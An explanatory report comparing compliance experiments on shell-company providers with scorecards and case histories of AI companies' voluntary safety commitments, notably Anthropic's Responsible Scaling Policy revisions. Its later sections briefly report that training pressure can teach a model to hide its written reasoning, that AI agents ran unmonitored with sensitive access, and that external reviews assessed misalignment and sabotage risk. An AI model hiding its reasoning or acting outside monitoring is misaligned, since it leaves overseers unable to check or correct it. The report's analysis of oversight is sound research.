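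The result is also a poor test of penalties. An email from a customer doesn't change a firm's chance of being fined, and a customer who mentions the penalties and then asks to avoid the rule looks suspicious. In tax havens, the email about penalties reduced full compliance from 40% to 24%, while the share of firms that didn't reply rose from 35% to 45%. Firms that would have asked for proper documents seem to have ignored the email instead.

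Researchers can imitate a bribe by email more easily than a threat. *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) reports that firms complied less when the client offered to "pay a premium". This is more direct evidence for the enforcement account, because the offer increased what a firm could gain by breaking the rule without changing its knowledge or resources.

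### Why tax havens did better than rich countries

The largest differences were between groups of countries. The table combines all four versions of the email, with rounded figures calculated from Allred and colleagues' results.

| Response | Tax havens | OECD countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for certified photo ID | 37% | 13% | 10% |
| Asked for uncertified photo ID | 19% | 14% | 17% |
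| Asked for no photo ID | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| Refused the business | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Did not reply | 33% | 47% | 56% |

Non-replies make these figures harder to interpret, because a firm may ignore an email out of caution or because it is busy. Among firms that replied, those in tax havens still lead by a wide margin, with about 55% asking for certified identification, compared with 25% in OECD countries and 22% in developing countries.

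Lack of capacity can't explain why firms in rich countries did so much worse than firms in tax havens. Asking a client for a certified copy of a passport costs almost nothing, and OECD governments have more money and staff for supervision than most small islands. OECD firms were also more likely than those in developing countries to ask for no photo identification.

Pressure is a better explanation, because tax havens depend heavily on the incorporation business and are too weak to ignore FATF blacklisting. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022), Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared the experiment with a record of financial laws in 61 jurisdictions. In 1990 nearly all of them had weak rules by present standards. After 2000, the large economies pushed the tax havens to tighten their rules, and by 2015 many havens had stricter laws on paper than the countries that had pushed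 them.

But the experiment randomized only the emails, not the firms' locations, so the comparison between tax havens and rich countries has the same weakness as any other comparison between countries. For example, firms in tax havens were more likely to know the rules, and they may serve more foreign clients and have standard procedures for them. The finding is strong evidence against incapacity as the main cause of non-compliance in rich countries, but weaker evidence that pressure caused good behaviour elsewhere.

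Laws on paper were a poor guide to what firms did. Allred and colleagues compared the FATF's grades for each country with the behaviour of firms there. For two of the three relevant rules, the grades predicted almost nothing, and for the third they explained less than 4% of the variation. Grades based on the quality of AI companies' published safety frameworks may likewise be a poor guide to what those companies do.

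Stricter rules don't seem to have helped much since then. Findley, Gullo and colleagues describe a second round of emails in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many governments tightened their laws. Their initial results show no improvement in compliance and possibly a decline, although the list of firms had changed. They quote the FATF's president complaining in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers take "a basic tick-box approach".

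Banks have far larger compliance departments than the firms that sell shell companies. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real shell companies and used them to request accounts from internationally connected banks around the world. Some of the companies looked like risks for corruption or terrorist financing, while others looked harmless. Banks are supposed to be more careful with riskier customers, but ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reported in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) that banks and other financial firms were still willing to accept high-risk ones.

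### From small firms to AI developers

None of these experiments involved AI developers. The Indian plants and most of the incorporation firms were small businesses, and the rules they broke already existed in law or in international standards. In Gujarat, the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. Honest audits of a voluntary AI pledge would carry no such penalty unless a government imposed one, so they might change the audit reports but not how developers behave.

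A similar experiment on frontier developers would also have too few subjects. Suppose a government held a lottery to choose six of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR counted, audited those six strictly, and found that all six kept a promise that only two of the other six kept. Even if the audits did nothing, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The companies also respond to each other. If the audited six slowed down, the others might speed up to take their customers, and the comparison would exaggerate what audits could achieve if every company had them.

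Randomising within companies would be more practical. An outside team could repeat a random fifth of the safety tests that each developer reports, as the engineers did with pollution readings. Researchers posing as customers could also check whether developers enforce their own rules on who may use a model and for what. Both methods would produce many observations from few companies. Neither would show whether a company would give up a profitable model that had crossed the company's own danger threshold, because that decision comes up too rarely for a randomised experiment.

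## Scorecards of AI companies' voluntary commitments

Several groups have graded AI companies on their safety promises, mostly by reading what the companies publish. Their scorecards assess many companies on the same questions, so readers can check whether the companies that fall short are the poorest or those with the least to gain from keeping their promises. But the scorecards measure what companies disclose much better than what they do.

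### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is the most systematic of these. To apply their 30 yes-or-no indicators, they read each company's blog posts, research papers, model documentation and policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They accepted only documents that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

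The two scorers had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The paper calls this agreement substantial, but two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about 50% of the time. A gap of a few percentage points between two companies therefore means little.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The average was 52%. Some versions of the paper give 53% or 54%, apparently because Palantir has full marks for protecting model weights in their tables but zero in the text. The averages below use the zero.

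| Commitment | Average score | Companies that scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 0 |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-team models | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest problems | 35% | 5 |
| Reward reports of flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% | 11 |

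The 92% is misleading. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images but still got all four points for marking such content. Every company also got a point for joining a US government consortium and another for describing what its models can do. A company could therefore reach 20% without doing much. Apple did make audio or image models and got none of the four points, so it finished below companies to which the promise to mark such content hardly applied.

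### Early signers, late signers and rich companies

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6% (about 43% if Palantir is given zero for weights). Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the first group's extra two months probably didn't matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

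Inflection's score supports this. The other six early signers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, and averaged 74.4%. Inflection signed on the same day but never joined the forum, and scored 37%, no better than a typical late signer. The commitments probably required less change from the leading developers because they described work those companies were already doing.

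Companies' wealth doesn't explain their scores. Apple and Nvidia are among the most valuable companies in the world and scored 13% and 50%, while Anthropic, which is far smaller, scored 80%. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, which may partly explain its score. The low scores of two small companies, Inflection and Stability AI, could support the managerial account, but that account doesn't easily explain why IBM got no points for red-teaming.

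None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company delayed or withheld a model, so the study hardly covers the promises that competition would make hard to keep. It is therefore a weak test of whether the leading developers, which also compete hardest with each other, break the most promises, as the enforcement account might seem to predict.

### Vague promises and unprofitable ones

Vague wording does not seem to have caused most failures, since the vaguest promises did not have the lowest scores. The commitment on societal risks, which includes "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", averaged 55%, while the much more specific promise to reward reports of flaws averaged 34%.

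This is weaker evidence against the managerial account than it looks. The graders gave credit for any constructive step toward a vague goal, so a company could easily get the point for a vague promise, whatever it intended. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

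Comparing promises within a single commitment is more informative. Under public reporting, all 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues found that only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported the results of safety evaluations. Describing a model's capabilities helps a company sell it, whereas publishing safety results can embarrass the company and requires it to run the tests first. Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM got no point for reporting results, though all three could afford to run the tests.

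Information sharing shows a similar pattern. All 16 companies had joined a forum, but only seven belonged to one that clearly circulated information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a US government institute test their models. So companies mostly did the parts that had no downside for them or were good for business, which fits the enforcement account.

The promise to reward reports of flaws is probably the study's best test of companies' conduct. A bounty only works if the company advertises it, so a zero probably means the company had none for its AI systems. All seven July signers got at least one of the two points, but Adobe was the only later signer to get any. Salesforce already paid outsiders for reporting security flaws, but didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Extending it to them would have cost very little, so inability is a poor explanation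 for Salesforce's zero.

Neglect is a better explanation. A managerial scholar could reasonably say that a few reminders might have fixed the problem, but nobody had the job of sending them. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so this case tests neither the managerial remedy nor the enforcement remedy.

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, many of them probably because they keep their security measures secret. Some signatories hardly develop models and may have had little to protect. Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls. Each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues think the others could disclose more without weakening their security.

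### Silence and inaction

A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did, and one way to find out is to ask. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä contacted the seven original signatories in 2024 for an *MIT Technology Review* article that Wang and colleagues cite, and all but Inflection answered. She too found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or rewards for outside reports. The pattern therefore doesn't come only from the researchers' choice of documents, although Heikkilä also relied largely on what companies told her.

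The study also can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. Comparing members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies, would be hard here because most of the leading American developers signed.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to grade, since it specified a document and a deadline, the summit in France that opened on 10 February 2025. METR's list of published policies, dated 8 February, includes Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The list gives those eight only as examples, and METR had counted twelve by December, so the number that met the deadline was probably between eight and twelve. xAI's framework was still a draft in February.

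By December 2025, according to METR, the 20 signatories stood as follows.

| | Original 16 signatories | Four that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | 10 | 2 (Magic and Nvidia) |
| Published something narrower | 2 (IBM and Samsung) | 0 |
| Published nothing | 4 (Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) | 2 (01.AI and MiniMax) |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

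At least two of the six silent companies still had no framework in June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, identified them as Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). It found that DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments, had none either. On frameworks, the index's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D− and Mistral and DeepSeek an F, so each grade went to one company that had signed and one that hadn't. Four companies are too few to prove anything, but signing made no visible difference among them.

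Inability is again a weak explanation for why some companies didn't publish a framework. The promise was clear, a framework can be short, and Magic, a small start-up, wrote one. METR had also posted draft frameworks for companies to adapt, including one for developers that hadn't yet reached the frontier, and offered to advise anyone who asked. Some of the companies without a framework may have thought their models too weak to pose severe risks, but they could have said so in a page.

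### What the published frameworks contain

A company that published a framework kept its promise to publish, even if the framework commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the contents of all twelve frameworks. They work mainly for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

The scorecard has 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable and responds to them, and who makes the decisions. Each criterion gets a score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

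Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues admit that the standard is aspirational, since older industries had decades to develop these practices. A fairer benchmark is what AI companies have already promised. A framework that copied the best-scoring company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

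The gap between the median and the best practice was widest in governance, where copying the best practice would raise the median score from 20% to 75%. Appointing an executive responsible for risk or involving internal auditors requires no scientific breakthrough. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic's described a risk officer's role in detail. Companies seem more reluctant than unable to take these steps, although a small company might reasonably find such posts excessive.

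The commitments were often vague where keeping them would be most burdensome. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most used wording that left steps such as pausing development to their own discretion. Stelling and colleagues conclude that an outsider often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The companies wrote these texts themselves, so the ambiguity is at least partly their choice. Downs made a similar argument about vague treaties.

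Even a perfect score would show only that a company has made the right promises in writing. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and risks, although its framework commits it to sharing evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade companies on more than their documents. For its July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include test results, real-world harms and the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute also sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the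 grades.

Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index assesses companies' whistleblowing policies separately from their conduct. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy. Reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. For example, Meta's written policy was reasonable, but it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

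The index is still a poor measure of compliance, because many of its indicators concern things companies never promised. A company's grade depends partly on whether it answered the institute's questionnaire, and on whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It leaves out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues gave zeros for the same lack of disclosure, so a secretive but careful company would fare quite differently on the two scorecards.

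### Where the raters disagree

Despite these differences, the raters agree about who is near the top.

| Company | White House commitments (end of 2024) | Framework contents (2025) | Safety index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
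| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The first two scorecards rank the eight companies they both cover in much the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). This could be because careful companies are careful about everything, or because both scorecards give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

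The scorecards differ most clearly on Google and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework sets out concrete threat scenarios and firmer plans for monitoring released models, while Google's uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They report that AI Lab Watch, another tracker, gave Google 20% and Meta only 5% because it also counted safety research and other conduct. Neither ranking is wrong, since Google did more safety work but promised less. Judging whether a company keeps its word requires knowing both what it promised and what it did.

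### Changes over time

The grades have moved little. In 2024 the first edition of the index gave Anthropic a C and the other five companies a D+ or lower, according to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Future of Life Institute reviewers raised Meta's grade, lowered those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, and left three unchanged. Some grades may have fallen because the index added indicators on serious incidents and military use. Publicity therefore hasn't produced a general improvement so far, although nobody knows how the companies would have behaved without it.

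The overall grades also do not reflect changes in the promises themselves. Over the same period, five of the nine companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. But the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

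A company can gain points for adding detail to its framework while loosening the rule that would burden it most. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the panel still gave Anthropic's framework a B−, the best grade of the nine. The enforcement account predicts this, since a longer document burdens a company far less than a promise to pause.

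## Case histories of AI company promises kept, missed and withdrawn

A scorecard can show that a company dropped a promise, but the timing and the company's explanation are better evidence of why. The known cases are a biased sample, because outsiders can easily notice a missing document but not a skipped safety test, and promises kept on schedule get little attention. Companies that disclose more also give their critics more to criticise. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of its own policy, so its many known lapses don't show that it breaks promises more often than its competitors.

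### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework from an AI company. In it, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

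Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund trace changes to the clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

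Unlike the 2023 clause, which covered a situation that might never arise, the 2024 clause covered ordinary competition with a less careful company. The pause commitment was conditional from then on, but many people still thought it was binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it.

### The lapses Anthropic reported in 2024

When it published the second version, Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) still lists the four shortcomings it found in its log of revisions:

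- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
- Tests in one area weren't designed to show that a model was a safe distance below the threshold, as the policy required.

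Anthropic said that the delay had made the late tests better, that the policy was ambiguous in places, and that nobody yet knew how to measure the required safety margin with confidence. It concluded that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk.

The managerial account fits these lapses well. They were small, Anthropic disclosed them itself, and at least one was due to a requirement that the science couldn't meet. But Anthropic resolved several of them by relaxing the rules, for example by extending the testing interval to six months and replacing the fixed safety margin with informal estimates. It was also the only judge of how serious the lapses were. The incomplete tests matter more than the three-day delay, because a model can look safer than it is if testers don't push it hard enough.

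### The safeguards it put in place

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards that its policy called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wasn't sure the model had reached the threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons, but couldn't rule it out. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

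The safeguards are some evidence that a voluntary rule can change what a company does, because no law required them. Anthropic (2026) says that the need to comply pushed it to develop better classifiers. The classifiers also cost money to run. In Anthropic's tests, an early version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, although later versions added much less.

The security half of the standard is less impressive. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, and narrowed the list of potential thieves that Anthropic had to protect its model weights from. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model without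 safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk.

That may be right, but when a company narrows a standard just before meeting it, outsiders cannot tell whether it could have met the old one. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, though it called the revision minor.

According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that its classifiers also had an eleven-month gap in coverage, which it hadn't noticed at the time. Incapacity explains this better than incentive, since Anthropic gained little from a gap it didn't know about. An outside team checking the classifiers regularly might have found it sooner.

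### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's list includes keeping the ASL-3 protections. The industry list includes security strong enough to stop most theft by governments, roughly Level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

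In exchange, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them. It also promised a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. By April it had met two of these goals, by launching some security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. These achievements are real but modest, since launching research projects is much easier than making them succeed.

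The policy's whole history is mixed.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three, a broader escape clause, and a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Another weapons threshold, but no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider covered by the security standard | Looser |
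| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause, but new Risk Reports and a roadmap | Looser on restraint, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer research threshold, and a statement that Anthropic may still pause | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | New powers over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the board | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
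| 3.4, July 2026 | A revised research threshold, fewer staff entitled to see the full Risk Report, and a duty to disclose redactions | Mixed |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the July revision, lets the company show the full report to as few as 200 of the staff with regular clearance, where version 3.0 gave it to all of them. The change matters because version 3.0 relied on employees to object if the public report left out too much.

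Version 3.0 also contains conditional promises. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a model able to speed up research dramatically, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

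These rules don't require Anthropic to delay in the case that seems most likely, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the listed cases, but this intention isn't binding. The condition about competitors is also hard to meet, because it requires strong evidence about all of them, and Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

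### How good Anthropic's reasons were

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement: thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. Scholars of the managerial school would classify these as ambiguity, changed circumstances and incapacity.

Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. This ambiguity explains why Anthropic found it hard to persuade others to act, but not why it had to drop its commitment to pause, because in 2025 it had dealt with the same ambiguity by assuming the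 worst and adding the safeguards.

The argument from incapacity is partly convincing. Anthropic cites a RAND report, according to which the highest security standard, Level 5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But the standard that Anthropic moved to its industry list is roughly Level 4. A single company may be unable to meet that standard at an acceptable cost, but that is a judgement about cost rather than capacity.

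All three reasons stem from a collective action problem. Anthropic argues in its policy that if it paused and its rivals didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument is sound if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and a pause wouldn't lead anyone else to slow down. But every developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals. A researcher who resigned in September 2026 said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Williams and Freund question the second condition because they think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger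 and might have prompted governments to act.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic also acknowledges that the feared situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before any pause was required. The enforcement account would predict this for a deep promise that was about to become burdensome, but an honest company that foresaw the same problem might do the same thing. The case therefore shows fairly clearly that incentives influenced Anthropic, without showing bad faith.

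Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also say that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that it could have made unconditional promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. In Anthropic's favour, they note that it lowered none of its existing safeguards and that its reports also cover models used only inside the company. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they saw less loss in the change.

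The worry that other companies would imitate Anthropic was reasonable. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause pledges. But these companies faced the same competition as Anthropic, so they might have done this without its example.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Anthropic argues that its old policy gave it an incentive to find its own models harmless, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

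Once a model could do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company's old policy required a detailed argument about the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised at an earlier launch, so it did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

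The new policy weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. If Anthropic finds that a model can dramatically speed up research, it still has duties, including getting an outside review if it heavily redacts its report. On 8 July 2026 the company again redefined the threshold for that finding, so that a model doesn't cross it if other factors slow progress enough to cancel out even a large speedup from AI.

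METR examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that redefines a threshold while its models are close to it may be fixing a bad definition or avoiding an awkward finding. The timing is consistent with both, and someone outside the company would need to judge which it was.

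### METR's reviews

Version 3.0 left most of the checking to Anthropic, but METR has reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research.

Anthropic published its second report in August. METR's October review covered the section on misalignment, where Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"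 and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

If the models are safe only because their abilities are limited, that protection will weaken as they improve, which is when a promise to pause would have mattered most.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's comments changed none of their conclusions. This counts in the company's favour, but the veto is still a drawback because the public doesn't see a review that a company blocks. The review was also fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

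Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment in September 2026 and acted on the promise within about a month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gave the first results in November, reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still cannot check it.

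The August report also contained admissions that no outsider could have forced. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several. In one case, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, training had put pressure on the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic had less reason to publish such details under its old policy, so the switch from restraint to disclosure did produce useful information.

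### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of prominent critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the danger, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, led the effort, and the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the center's newsletter.

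The signatories have little else in common. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they include Guillaume Verdon, who, under the name Beff Jezos, helped found a movement for faster AI development. Nate Soares, who wants to halt the race to superintelligence, also signed. Some have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which Anthropic had named a month earlier as a possible outside evaluator.

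Anthropic did weaken its pledges, as charged. It is unfair to say it did so "quietly" in version 3.0, which it announced and explained at length, but the word fits its narrowing of the security standard in May 2025 somewhat better. Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends on what it is compared with. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low, and the company ranks near the top of the scorecards, but neither finding means that its safeguards would be good enough for more powerful models.

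In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin had listed version 3.0 among nine actions that seemed to contradict the company's mission. He also objected to a separate compliance document, which he said contained no binding rules on models used inside the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both version 3.0 and the document as necessary for flexibility and admitted mistakes on other points. His broader argument was that Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards only if it is one of the leading developers.

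The criticism brought little visible financial penalty. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share sale in history. The statement came too late for the sale to be much of a test of its effect, but investors had known for nine months that the pause commitment had been withdrawn. They may have preferred a company that couldn't be forced to stop selling its product. The study of corporate emissions targets likewise found no significant fall in share prices when companies missed theirs.

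### Google and the meaning of "release"

Google had promised in the White House commitments to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for all significant new "public releases". On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to paying subscribers, and within days to everyone. It did not publish a model card until 16 April. The first card was six pages long, and critics said it lacked detail.

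Google said that the model was "experimental" and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It said it had already tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments on openness. Google replied that it was honouring them.

Google counted from the model's general availability in June, which made the card two months early, while critics counted from when the public could first use the model, which made it three weeks late. The critics have the better argument, because a promise to inform the public serves its purpose only if the information arrives when people start using the model. A company also shouldn't be able to choose when that duty begins by choosing how to label a release.

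Google probably didn't lack the capacity to comply, since it has enormous resources and said the tests were done. But the wording left room for dispute, and competition gave Google a reason to take advantage of that, because an "experimental" release let it offer users a leading model without waiting for the paperwork. This is one of the easier failures to prevent, since the commitments could define a release as the first day members of the public can use a model.

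### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its research teams. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune magazine then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

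OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Many people took this to mean a fifth of all its computing power. To use invented figures, if the company had secured 100 units by July 2023 and 1,000 two years later, the promise would cover 20 units, or 2% of the later total. Spread evenly over four years, that would give the team five units a year. The company could also leave most of the use to the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. It never published figures that would let anyone check whether it kept the promise.

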